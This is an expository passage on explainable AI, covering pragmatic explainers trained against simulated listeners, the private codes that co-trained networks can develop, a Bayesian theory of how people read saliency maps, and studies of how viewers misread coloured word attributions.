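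Andreas and Klein included the speaker's probability because a program that searches only for captions the modelled listener gets right might find strings of words that trigger the right answer but don't resemble human language. Requiring captions that the literal speaker would plausibly write keeps the search close to the way people use words.

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained the explainer itself instead of filtering its output. Their program explained why a photograph showed a particular species of bird. A caption such as "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" describes a western grebe correctly but also fits a Laysan albatross, so a good explanation should mention the grebe's red eye. To encourage this, they rewarded each trial sentence $\tilde{w}$ with $R(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w})$, the probability that another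 program assigned to the correct species $C$ from the sentence alone. They added this reward to the usual training signal for captions, which favours sentences like those that people wrote for the same picture.

A sentence is a series of separate word choices, so the reward has no gradient that training could follow directly. Hendricks and colleagues used a standard identity from reinforcement learning:

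$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\,[R(\tilde{w})] = \mathbb{E}\,[R(\tilde{w})\, \nabla \log p(\tilde{w})]$$

In practice, the program samples a sentence and then makes it more probable in proportion to its reward.

The program that read the sentences identified the right species for only 22% of new human-written sentences, though random guessing among the 200 species would be right 0.5% of the time. Hendricks and colleagues think that many of the sentences didn't identify a species. But they had trained this program on human-written sentences and kept it fixed while training the program that wrote sentences, so "red eye" kept whatever meaning it had in the human-written ones.

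### Scoring an explanation by what a student can predict

*The Explanation Game* (2020) scores explanations by how well they communicate a classifier's output. An explainer sends a message about an input to a "layperson", a simple program such as a linear classifier, which must predict the original classifier's output from the message alone. The score, called the communication success rate, is the share of inputs for which the layperson predicts correctly. This is the same measure as prediction agreement, except that a program replaces the person.

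An explainer can get a perfect score without explaining anything. Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the explainer always highlights "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. A layperson program that has learned this convention will recover every output, but the highlights don't show how the classifier produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg's heat map of punctuation marks worked the same way.

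Pruthi and colleagues closed this loophole by showing the student model explanations only while it was learning to imitate the classifier. The student then had to predict the classifier's outputs on new inputs without explanations, so highlighting "the" and "a" didn't help. Fernandes and colleagues (2022) went further and trained the explainer to produce explanations that help a student learn more.

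### Short lists of claims

In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the rational speech act model into the training of an explainer for image classifiers. The first version, from May 2025, reports experiments with birds, everyday objects and chest X-rays. They have since revised the paper under a new title, and a short version from November 2025, *Adaptive Explanations via Direct Preference Optimization*, covers only the X-rays.

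The explanations are short lists of claims from a fixed vocabulary, each marked true or false. For birds, the vocabulary contains 312 claims, such as "black wing" and "all-purpose bill", and each list contains six of them. The explainer is a network that receives the numbers the classifier computes from the picture and uses to produce its answer. The simulated listener is another network, which predicts the classifier's answer from the list alone.

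For a picture $x$, a list $u$ and the classifier's answer $\hat{y}$, the two networks should together achieve the highest possible average of

$$\log P(u \mid x) + \alpha \log P_L(\hat{y} \mid u)$$

The second term is larger when the listener gives the classifier's answer a higher probability. The first depends on claim accuracy, which Teneggi and colleagues call "fidelity" and compute as

$$\text{claim accuracy} = \frac{\text{TP} + \gamma\,\text{TN}}{|u|}$$

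where TP is the number of claims correctly marked true, TN the number correctly marked false, and $|u|$ the length of the list. They set $\gamma$ to 0.4, so a correct denial earns less than half as much as a correct assertion. Only about 30 of the 312 claims are true of a typical bird photograph, and without this discount the explainer could fill its lists with features that the bird obviously lacks.

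With $\alpha$ at zero, the explainer has no incentive except claim accuracy, and Teneggi and colleagues call it literal. Their pragmatic explainer uses an $\alpha$ of 0.2. To rank candidate lists, they add the claim accuracy to $\alpha$ times the listener's probability. Here are four invented lists for a photograph of a goldfinch:

| List | Claim accuracy | Listener's probability for "goldfinch" | Score |
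|---|---|---|---|
| Six true claims that fit many birds | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| Six true claims, one of them distinctive | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| Five features the bird has and one it lacks, all marked correctly | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| Five true claims and one falsehood | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The list with a falsehood scores higher than the list that is entirely true but vague. Taking the logarithm of the probability, as in the objective above, gives the same order. The objective therefore penalizes false claims, but it can still favor a list that contains one. In the experiments, the pragmatic explainer's claims about birds were about as accurate as the literal explainer's, but its claims about chest X-rays were less accurate.

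### Preference pairs and the training loop

The explainer never learns the scores themselves. It learns only which of two lists is better, through a method called direct preference optimisation that researchers developed for training language models on human preferences. Four candidate lists give six pairs, each with a preferred list $u^+$ and a rejected list $u^-$. Training then reduces

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{S(u^+ \mid x)}{S_{\text{ref}}(u^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{S(u^- \mid x)}{S_{\text{ref}}(u^- \mid x)}\right)$$

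where $S$ is the explainer in training, $S_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from the previous round, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of a round the explainer and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. Suppose the explainer then doubles the probability of the preferred list and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.6, the value Teneggi and colleagues used, $\sigma$ rises to about 0.70. Measuring every change against the old copy discourages the explainer from changing abruptly.

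Both networks start with random settings, and each round of training has four steps:

1. The explainer writes four lists for every training picture, and the program ranks them using the current listener.
2. Direct preference optimisation updates the explainer.
3. The new explainer writes eight more lists for every picture.
4. The listener trains on these lists to predict the classifier's answers.

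The classifier stays the same throughout.

Comparisons are attractive because people can say which of two explanations they prefer even if they can't describe their preferences mathematically. Teneggi and colleagues present the method as suitable for cases where no model of the listener exists. But in their experiments every comparison came from the scoring rule and a simulated listener, so they haven't yet shown that the loop works with human preferences.

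The listener is trained as well because real people may learn from an explainer and change their beliefs over time. However, the simulated listener gets far more practice than a person would. With 9,430 training photographs of birds, it studies about 75,000 lists in each round, together with the classifier's answers.

### What the simulated listeners recovered

Teneggi and colleagues compared their two explainers with V-IP, an earlier method that selects the most informative claims one at a time. The last three columns show how often the simulated listener recovered the classifier's answer:

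| Pictures | Possible answers | Claims per list | V-IP | Literal | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 26.2% | 13.5% | 52.8% |
| ImageNet subset | 300 | 12 | 51.1% | 33.7% | 67.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | not tested | 84.6% | 98.7% |

The literal explainer is easy to beat because nothing in its training favours claims that separate one species from another. V-IP is a stronger baseline, and the pragmatic explainer roughly doubled its result on birds. V-IP does better with longer lists and overtakes the pragmatic explainer on the ImageNet pictures at more than 40 claims. That advantage may not matter much, because a viewer is unlikely to read 40 claims about a photograph.

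To simulate listeners with different preferences, Teneggi and colleagues divided the claims into groups and made the listener less certain when a list strayed from its preferred groups:

$$P_L(\hat{y} \mid u) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\xi(u)}{\tau \cdot \text{KL}(g(u)\,\|\,\pi) + 1}\right)$$

Here $\xi(u)$ contains the listener's scores for the possible answers, $\pi$ is its preferred mix of groups, $g(u)$ is the mix in the list, and KL measures how much the two mixes differ. The earlier scores of 5 for song sparrow, 4 for house finch and 0 for boat gave the sparrow a probability of 73%. If the mismatch makes the denominator 2, the scores shrink to 2.5, 2 and 0, and that probability falls to 59%.

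For the X-rays, a simulated doctor preferred medical findings such as "pneumothorax", and a simulated patient preferred everyday descriptions that Teneggi and colleagues had prepared with a radiologist's help. In both cases the explainer shifted towards the preferred vocabulary, and the listener still recovered the classifier's answers as often as before. This shows that the explainer can learn a preference from comparisons between lists alone. The experiment provides little evidence about real patients, because the simulated patient loses confidence when it receives a medical term but never misunderstands one.

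### Forty people and five birds

Teneggi and colleagues then gave the lists to 40 people recruited online. The participants first learned the names of a bird's body parts and saw two photographs of each of five species, labelled Bird A to Bird E because names such as "black and white warbler" would give the answer away. They had to pass three quizzes before the test. In each of 20 trials, they read a list of claims without seeing the picture and chose one of the five birds. The lists came from V-IP, a random explainer, the literal explainer, the pragmatic explainer, and a version of the pragmatic explainer that had learned to favour claims about the head, colours and patterns.

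Overall, participants identified more birds with the pragmatic explainers' lists, especially those from the version with limited topics. The results for individual species are less encouraging. Teneggi and colleagues discuss three of the five in detail:

| Species | Simulated listener, all topics | Simulated listener, limited topics | People, all topics | People, limited topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
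| American goldfinch | 100% | 96% | 52% | 79% |
| Wilson's warbler | 83% | 96% | 60% | 36% |
| Black and white warbler | 100% | 87% | 71% | 94% |

For the goldfinch, the unrestricted explainer listed a black eye, a yellow belly, yellow underparts, a solid-coloured belly, a bill shorter than the head, and yellow colouring overall. Wilson's warbler, one of the other four birds, is also yellow. When the explainer's topics were limited, its list included a black forehead, which no other bird in the test had, and accuracy rose from 52% to 79%.

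The same limit made Wilson's warbler harder to identify. The unrestricted list included an "all-purpose bill", which helps distinguish the warbler from the cone-billed goldfinch. The limited list could not mention the bill and included yellow or solid-coloured parts of the body instead. Teneggi and colleagues conclude that researchers need human data to model people's preferences. But the missing bill doesn't fully account for the bad list, because the explainer also left out the warbler's dark crown, even though the limit allowed claims about the head.

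In all three rows of the table, the explainer that worked better for the simulated listener worked worse for people. The simulated listener therefore failed even the easier test that Kenny and colleagues proposed for stand-ins, which is to rank explanations in the same order as people do. The species may not be typical, because Teneggi and colleagues picked them out for discussion. Each human percentage also comes from only about 32 answers. If those answers are independent, the margin of error is about 22 points for the goldfinch's gain of 27 points and 24 points for the warbler's loss of 24, so a larger study might find smaller differences. It would also need to include other species, because these five were among those the simulated listeners identified best.

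The literal explainer's list for the goldfinch led only 6% of participants to the right answer, well below the 20% expected from guessing. Its claims were true, but none of them mentioned yellow. Perhaps people assumed that a list describing a bright yellow bird would include its color, and so ruled out both yellow birds.

The task also differs from most real uses of an explanation, because a viewer can usually see both the picture and the classifier's answer. A list that lets her work out the answer distinguishes one species from others, but she may also want to know what the classifier relied on.

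### Private codes

An explainer and a listener that train together can develop a private code that lets the listener recover the answer but that nobody else would understand. The simulated listener's perfect score on the goldfinch looks like an example. Each of the six claims in the unrestricted list also appears in at least one of the lists that the explainers wrote for Wilson's warbler. Anyone who reads the list literally can't tell which of the two yellow birds it describes and should be right about half the time, which is close to the 52% that people achieved. Yet the simulated listener always chose the goldfinch, even though Wilson's warbler was among the 200 species it could have chosen. Unless the lists for other goldfinch photographs were more specific, the listener must have learned which combinations of claims the explainer tends to write for each species.

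A private code has to be learned through practice with a particular explainer, so someone meeting that explainer for the first time won't know it. Pragmatic reasoning doesn't require this practice. In the mushroom example, anyone who knew the available cues could work out what the speaker's choice implied.

Requiring true claims doesn't prevent such a code. If 30 claims are true of a photograph, there are 593,775 possible sets of six, more than enough to give each of 200 species its own arbitrary but truthful set. For the chest X-rays, the list only has to convey yes or no. The pragmatic explainer's listener recovered the answer for 231 of the 234 test scans, from claims that were less accurate than the literal explainer's. That could be a sign of a code, but findings such as fluid in the lungs are also good evidence of the lung opacity the classifier was meant to detect.

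Teneggi and colleagues found that both explainers wrote more uniform lists for photographs of the same species than the human annotations justified. The pragmatic explainer's lists were more alike than the annotations for every species. They attribute this uniformity to cooperation, since using the same explanation every time for a given answer is an easy way to make sure the listener understands. Some uniformity is expected because the marks that distinguish a species are much the same in every photograph. But a list that is the same for every goldfinch can't show a viewer why the classifier recognised a particular one. Hendricks and colleagues would call such a list a definition, because it depends only on the class, whereas an explanation should also be about the particular image.

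One way to look for a private code between the explainer and its listener is to test the explainer with a listener trained separately. *ShapeGlot* (2019) did this with a program that described three-dimensional shapes, using half the data to train the listener inside the speaker and the other half to train the listener that tested it. The separate listener picked the right shape 92.2% of the time, compared with 78.7% for people who read the descriptions. The two listeners had similar designs, so they may have interpreted descriptions in ways that people don't. Still, people did 10.4 percentage points better with the pragmatic speaker than with the literal one, so much of what works on a simulated listener can also work on people.

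Comparing a program's messages with those people would choose gives another kind of evidence. In a game about identifying colours, *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (2021) found that pragmatic reasoning made listeners more successful but made speakers' choices less like people's. The paper suggests that one version of the speaker departed from ordinary usage by exploiting small differences in the network's word meanings. It does not establish whether people would have understood the unusual messages.

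The older systems for describing pictures were partly protected against codes because their listeners learned from human language. Teneggi and colleagues' listener learns mainly from the explainer's own lists, and the two networks adapt to each other. An obvious remedy would be to train the listener on the human annotations of the bird photographs and keep it fixed, as Hendricks and colleagues did with their reader. The explainer would then have to mention something like the black forehead to convey "goldfinch". But a fixed listener can't represent a person who learns from the explanations.

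### Claims about the picture

The training process checks every claim against the picture, using human annotations for the birds, another program's outputs for the ImageNet pictures, and labels derived from medical reports for the X-rays. It doesn't check whether the classifier used the features described. Suppose a classifier has learned to output "song sparrow" whenever it detects a garden feeder. A list describing the bird's streaked breast and short bill would be true of the picture and would lead the listener to "song sparrow", so it would score well on both parts of the objective. A developer who suspected that the classifier was relying on the feeder would wrongly conclude that it was recognising the bird.

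Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer can make any true claim about the picture, and contrast this with methods that look for the concepts a classifier uses internally. Hendricks and colleagues made the same distinction between "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model reached its output, and "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits that output. They chose justifications because they thought these would be more useful to people without detailed knowledge of computer vision. That may be true of someone learning to recognise grebes, but she can't find out from a justification when the classifier is right for the wrong reason.

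The explainer's one connection to the classifier is that it works from the classifier's internal description of the picture. If that description contained no information about colour, the explainer's claims about colour would be random and useless to the listener. But the description can contain far more than the classifier uses for a particular answer. It could represent both the breast and the feeder, even if only the feeder affected the answer.

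Teneggi and colleagues report that the pragmatic listener tended to do well on the classes where the classifier was accurate, which they take as evidence that their explanations carry information about the classifier. Across bird species, the classifier's accuracy accounted for 25% of the variation in the pragmatic listener's accuracy, compared with 2% for the literal listener. On the ImageNet classes, the figures were 41% and 10%. They note that neither the explainer nor the listener had seen the correct labels. However, a species with unmistakable markings will be easy both to classify from a photograph and to identify from a list of features, so this correlation could arise even if the classifier and the explainer relied on different markings.

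For future work, they suggest counting a claim as accurate only if a statistical test shows that the feature affects the classifier's predictions. The explainer would then get no credit for citing the streaked breast in the feeder example. The vocabulary would also need to change, because none of the bird collection's 312 claims is about the background.

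## What viewers take a saliency map to say

The simulated listeners in the bird study did not represent real people well because they interpreted the same lists differently from people. To choose a saliency map for a real viewer, an explainer needs to know how people form beliefs about the model from the map's coloured regions. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), Yang and colleagues proposed a theory of this process that predicts people's answers for each picture.

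### Comparing the map with one's own

The theory assumes that people begin by projecting, so they expect a classifier to label a picture as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the maps they would have drawn themselves, one for each label they are considering, and shift towards the label whose map it resembles more. Bayes' rule turns this into numbers. For a picture $x$, a map $e$ and a label $c$,

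$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

The prior $P(c \mid x)$ is the viewer's guess about the classifier's label before she sees the map. The likelihood $p(e \mid c, x)$ is the probability that she would have given this map herself to explain the label $c$. It depends on how similar the map is to $e^P_c$, the one she would have drawn:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\bigl(-\lambda\,[1 - \text{sim}(e, e^P_c)]\bigr), \qquad \text{sim}(e, e^P_c) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e^P_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_{c,i})^2}}$$

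The similarity measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they highlight entirely separate pixels. The decay rate $\lambda$ controls how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps diverge. Yang and colleagues took the exponential form from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed in 1987 that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less alike.

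In one of their trials, people who saw only the picture tended to think that the classifier had labelled it "toaster", while those who also saw the map were confident that the label was "quill", which was correct. With invented numbers and a decay rate of 5, the theory would explain the change like this:

| Label | Prior | Similarity to the viewer's own map | $e^{-5(1-\text{sim})}$ | Belief after the map |
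|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| Quill | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.223 | 0.75 |

Multiplying each prior by the number in the fourth column gives 0.0147 for toaster and 0.0446 for quill, and dividing each by their sum gives the last column. The $\lambda$ in front of the exponential is the same for both labels, so it cancels.

### When a faithful map moves no one

Dividing one label's final probability by the other's shows what makes a map informative:

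$$\frac{P(\text{quill} \mid e, x)}{P(\text{toaster} \mid e, x)} = \frac{P(\text{quill} \mid x)}{P(\text{toaster} \mid x)} \times \exp\bigl(\lambda\,[\text{sim}_{\text{quill}} - \text{sim}_{\text{toaster}}]\bigr)$$

The viewer's update depends only on the difference between the two similarities. In the example, the difference is 0.5, which multiplies the odds on quill by about 12. If a viewer would highlight the same region for both labels, every map is equally similar to her two drawings, so the exponential is 1 and her beliefs don't change. A birdwatcher who would outline the whole bird for both "song sparrow" and "house finch" can't learn from any map which one the program predicted, however faithful the map is.

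A map also can't change the viewer's belief much when the two drawings are almost the same. If their cosine similarity is $s$, no map can produce a difference greater than $\sqrt{2 - 2s}$. For $s = 0.98$ the limit is 0.2, so with a decay rate of 5 even the best map would multiply the odds by less than 2.8. The viewer who started 20% sure of "quill" would end up at most about 40% sure.

A designer could therefore ask a few people to draw the important regions for each label before computing any maps. If the drawings for different labels look the same, better attributions won't help these viewers work out the label, but a sentence about the bird's crown or a pair of example photographs might. The same applies to contrastive maps. A map that highlights a husky's eyes will lead a viewer to favor "husky" over "malamute" only if they would have marked the eyes more for a husky than for a malamute,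 which means they already know something about how the breeds differ.

It also affects how researchers should test maps. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) had people mark the parts of a painting that were relevant to a class such as "convex mirror", then rank seven saliency maps for that class. Such a ranking measures plausibility, but the top map could still be uninformative if it matched the parts people would mark for a competing class just as well. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people heat maps for photographs chosen to contain at least two different objects, and asked which class the model was focusing on. People would probably mark separate regions for two objects, so success on such photographs wouldn't show that maps can convey the difference between two breeds of dog.

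Specialists may notice the problem too. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed five saliency maps for a muscle disease, and none agreed, even somewhat, that the maps were specific. But they may have meant that the highlighted areas were too vague, rather than that the maps would have suited any diagnosis.

The theory seems least convincing for a map that highlights only the background. Such a map resembles neither drawing, so the formula predicts no change in the viewer's beliefs. A real viewer might instead decide that the classifier has gone wrong. This kind of general suspicion may have affected the earlier teaching experiment by Yang and colleagues.

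Using the formula as a target would bring back the steering problem, because the map that most strongly suggests "quill" highlights the features people would draw for a quill but not for a toaster, even if the classifier didn't use those features.

### The drawing experiment

Yang and colleagues found the 8-point rise in prediction agreement when they tested this theory on 89 photographs, 59 of them misclassified. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels they thought the classifier had given. One was the true label. The other was the classifier's answer if the classifier was wrong, or a class it easily confused with the true one if it was right. Forty-one people saw only the photographs, and their average answers served as the priors. Another 46 also saw saliency maps.

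Different participants used the mouse to draw around the important regions of each photograph, with 65 people drawing for the true label and 72 for the other. Yang and colleagues averaged the drawings for each label to get the map that viewers would supposedly have in mind. The decay rate was the only number they had to fit to people's answers.

Their regression results imply roughly these levels of prediction agreement:

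| | People without maps | People with maps | Theory's prediction for people with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| Classifier right | 86% | 83% | 84% |

The theory reproduced both the gain on errors and the small loss on correct answers, although its formula does not include whether the classifier was right. Across the 89 photographs, its predicted levels of agreement had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual levels. This correlation was not part of the registered plan, and it overstates how well the theory accounts for the effect of the maps. The theory starts from the answers of people who saw no maps, and those people already agreed with the classifier far more often when it was right, so some of the correlation would appear even if the theory were wrong about maps.

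Comparing the theory with three weaker versions is more informative. For each of the 89 photographs, Yang and colleagues fitted the decay rate on the other 88 and recorded the squared error of the prediction.

| Weaker version | How much larger its average squared error was | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only, ignoring the map | 0.014 | 0.004 to 0.024 |
| Pixel-by-pixel differences in place of cosine similarity | 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.010 |
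| A likelihood that does not fall steadily with dissimilarity | 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.025 |

The version that ignores the map gives a baseline for judging the size of these differences. The average rise was 8 points, with a standard deviation of 17 points across photographs, so predicting no change would give an average squared error of about 0.035. The full theory removed around 40% of that error. This is good evidence that people respond to the content of a map roughly as the theory describes, though much remains unexplained.

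The experiment supports the details less strongly. The version with pixel-by-pixel differences achieved about two-thirds of the same improvement. In the last version, the likelihood is the same for a similarity of 0.2 as for 0.8, so that version was easy to beat. Beating it shows that closer matches persuade people more, but many other falling curves might fit as well as an exponential.

A more serious problem is that the two drawing groups had different instructions. Participants given the true label enclosed the object, while those given the other label enclosed the regions they believed "the robot attended to". The theory is about the explanation a viewer would give herself, but the second group had to guess about the machine, so it is unclear whether people compare a map with their own explanation or with their guess about the machine. Yang and colleagues also excluded 95 of the 160 people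 who drew for the true label, because their drawings differed too much from the average. Some of them may not have been paying attention, but this rule also removes anyone who sees the picture differently. The stricter limit they had registered would have excluded even more people and led to the same conclusions.

Yang and colleagues mention other limits. Guessing a label differs considerably from auditing or debugging a model, and nobody has tested the theory on tables or text. Applying the theory also requires human drawings for every new picture, which will be expensive until a program can predict them.

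### The same map in different forms

The theory compares pixel values, but viewers see a picture a designer made from those values. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied how the choice of display affects people's judgments. They showed Grad-CAM maps as heat maps, as contour lines joining points of equal importance, or as masks marking everything above a threshold. Participants judged whether the map fitted an object in the photograph, meaning that it covered most of the object, including its most characteristic parts, and little else.

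The form of display made a significant difference, and people seemed to use the extra gradations in heat maps and contours. They were more likely to accept a map whose values were mostly very high or very low than one with many intermediate values. They were also more forgiving of maps that extended past the object's edges than of maps that missed part of the object.

Cosine similarity doesn't reflect this preference. An even patch of colour that covers the whole object plus an equal area of background has a similarity of 0.71 to the object's outline, and so does a patch that covers half of the object. If people prefer the larger patch, the theory needs a different measure of similarity. Zhao and colleagues asked only whether maps fitted objects, so their results don't show how much this preference would change anyone's beliefs about the classifier.

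### Coloured words

In text, a feature attribution usually appears as a coloured background behind each word, with darker colours for more important words. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that people misread this display, even though it looks straightforward.

They showed 50 people 150 sentences from English reviews and said that a model had judged whether each was positive or negative. For one word in each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it had been to the model. The shades of red were random, so long words were no darker on average than short ones. No rating is the correct one for a given shade, so Schuff and colleagues looked for anything besides the shade that predicted the ratings. In simplified form, they fitted

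$$\text{perceived importance} = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots$$

with further terms for the habits of each participant and the peculiarities of each sentence. If people had responded only to the colour, every curve except $f_1$ would have been flat.

Colour had by far the largest effect, but several other factors also had an effect. Schuff and colleagues then repeated the study twice, once with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and once with 60 new English speakers and attributions from a real model.

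| Influence on perceived importance | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, real attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How late in the study the sentence came | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour rank among the sentence's words | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative feeling of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |

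Only word length affected ratings in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. They probably rose because a longer word has a larger patch of colour behind it. The effect of rank suggests that people judge a shade against the others in the sentence, and some participants described doing this. One counted four levels of red and rated a word 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest.

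Participants gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, apparently mixing what the colours showed with what they would have relied on themselves. One participant rated a reddened full stop only 3 because they could not see why it would matter. Schuff and colleagues call this a bias, and for these colours it is one, since each shade was supposed to show how important the word was to the model. But attribution methods make mistakes, so a viewer who distrusts them has a reason to give some weight to their own expectations. The effect of word length is harder to defend in this way.

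### Correcting the display

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the third study. In one, they used the curves from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened those words in small steps. They calculated that this would remove 95% of the bias for the review "Great people!". When they tested the correction with participants, it stopped ratings from drifting during the study, but it replaced the old effect of word length with a new one that was just as distorting.

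The other remedy was a bar chart above the sentence. Every word gets a bar of the same width, so long words no longer have more colour, which completely removed the effect of word length. People still judged words relative to one another, although Schuff and colleagues had expected each bar's visible minimum and maximum to prevent this. Most of the other influences also remained under both remedies. For text, bars still seem the better default, since they fix the most consistent distortion and need no earlier data about viewers.

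Neither remedy deals with the way words form phrases. If a map colours "New" darkly and "York" lightly, a reader may not judge the two words separately. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), using 150 Wikipedia sentences with randomly coloured words. When a word had a medium shade and formed a common phrase with the word to its left, people rated it as more important if that left word was dark. When the words were unrelated, a dark neighbour on either side made the rated word seem less important by contrast.

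A second experiment with SHAP values also found that neighbours mattered, but the effects within phrases came from the word on the right. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP values of adjacent words depend on one another. They suggest that people look at the whole when words form a phrase, which draws ratings together, and at details when words are unrelated, which pushes ratings apart. This explanation fits the first experiment, but they borrowed it from psychology afterwards and didn't test it. Two of the three significant neighbour effects with random colours were also close to the usual 5% threshold. The safest conclusion is that neighbours can affect how people read a coloured word, but designers can't yet predict in which direction. The study did confirm the effect of word length for both random colours and SHAP values.

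### Reading numbers without expectations

People can project their own knowledge onto an animal classifier because they know what animals look like. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied what viewers do when they have little knowledge to project. Twenty students thought aloud while predicting a model's answers from five numbers, such as the alcohol and acidity of a wine. After each prediction, they saw the model's answer.

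Some participants saw signed feature attributions, where each bar pointed towards one answer or the other. All of them settled on adding up the bars, usually starting with the largest. Others saw unsigned scores, which showed how important each feature was but not which answer it supported. They came up with three strategies. Some recalled earlier wines with similar values for the important features. Some guessed from experience which answer each feature supported, then added up the scores. A few ignored the wine's values and looked only for patterns in the scores, for example expecting one answer whenever acidity scored higher than alcohol. Participants who were confused stopped using the scores altogether.

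Many saliency maps are also unsigned, so viewers may have to work out for themselves whether a highlighted region raised or lowered the output. The advantage of signs was clearest when the students had to guess the output, but adding up signed bars nearly gives the answer to that task, so the advantage doesn't show that they understood the model better.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into a computer model of the viewer. Like the theory of projection it uses an exponential measure of similarity, but it compares the present case $x$ with remembered cases $x'$ instead of comparing a map with an imagined one:

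$$S(x, x') = e^{-\alpha\, d(x, x')} \times (\Delta t)^{-\lambda}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the cases, $\alpha$ is how strongly distance counts, $\Delta t$ is the time since the viewer saw the earlier case, and $\lambda$ is now the rate of forgetting. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, a case from four minutes ago would count half as much as an equally similar one from one minute ago. The viewer's probability for an answer is that answer's share of the total similarity among the cases she can recall. These models matched people's decisions better than ordinary machine-learning stand-ins did. The two accounts probably describe different stages, with people projecting at first and relying more on remembered cases once they have seen the model's answers.

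### Summary or evidence

People highlight text for many reasons, such as to remember it, summarise it or pick out something surprising, and they may assume that a program does it for a similar purpose. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) concentrates on two purposes that a reader might reasonably assume. If she takes the highlights as a summary, she will think that the model picked them before deciding and that they contain everything it used. If she takes them as evidence, she will think that the model decided first and then picked words that support its answer.

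This matters for systems in which one network, the selector, picks some words and another, the predictor, answers from those words alone. Researchers call the highlighted words faithful because the predictor receives nothing else, but the selector may in effect have already determined the answer by choosing them. In an invented example, a reviewer writes that a film about the history of Iran was interesting but that they were "disappointed" it was too short. The selector reacts to "Iran", which it has learned to associate with negative reviews, and passes on only "disappointed", so the predictor answers "negative". A reader who treats the highlight as a summary will wrongly conclude that the country played no part.

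The pattern of highlights can also act as a private code for the system's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this by training a separate program to predict a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. For film reviews, the program was right 69% of the time with one published method and 54% with another, compared with 50% for random guessing. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the systems used such a code.

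They argue that an explanation should be faithful and should also work in the way its readers assume. For highlights, they propose reversing the order. The model $m$ first answers from the full text $x$, and the selector then looks for a set of words $h$ that leads to the same answer on its own:

$$m(h \odot x) = m(x)$$

where $h \odot x$ is the text with everything else hidden. The highlights can no longer influence the decision, and a reader who takes them as evidence will be right that they support it. Many sets of words may pass this check, so Jacovi and Goldberg choose among them by asking which words favour the answer over a particular foil.

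The new order makes one reading correct but doesn't ensure that people adopt it. If "disappointed" alone is enough for a negative answer, it passes the check even when the model's answer to the full review depended on "Iran". A reader who expects a summary would still be misled. Jacovi and Goldberg derived the two readings from research on human explanation and didn't measure how often viewers adopt each one. Until someone does, a caption such as "these words alone would give the same answer" is an easy way to tell readers what the highlights mean.

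## Whether people read a machine as a cooperative speaker

A reader who takes highlighted words for a summary is treating them as if a person had picked them out for her, so she may also draw conclusions from the words left unmarked. Grice's maxims explain why this inference is reasonable with a cooperative speaker. It may or may not be safe with a machine, depending on how the machine produced its message.

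### The argument from omission

The case for thinking that viewers will read too much into a saliency map has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A listener can infer something from what a speaker left out only if the speaker chose the message with that listener in mind.
2. A standard attribution method makes no such choice. It applies a fixed formula to a model, an input and a class.
3. A viewer who draws conclusions from what the map leaves out is therefore inferring more than the map supports.

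An imaginary classifier for chest X-rays adds 2 points to its "pneumonia" score for a shadow on the lung and 3 points for a printed mark showing that a portable scanner took the picture. The mark appears in both upper corners, and either copy earns the full 3 points. To make a saliency map, a program covers one part of the X-ray at a time and records how far the score falls. Covering the shadow lowers the score from 5 to 3, but covering either mark leaves it at 5 because the other copy is still visible. The map therefore shows the shadow in red and leaves both corners blank.

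A doctor who sees this map may conclude that the program ignored the printed marks. That would be reasonable if a colleague who had studied the program had pointed only to the shadow, because the colleague would surely have mentioned the marks if they mattered. But the marks account for 3 of the 5 points. Each value on the map correctly shows what happens when only that part is covered, but the doctor had a different question in mind. Shapley values would have given 2 points to the shadow and 1.5 to each mark.

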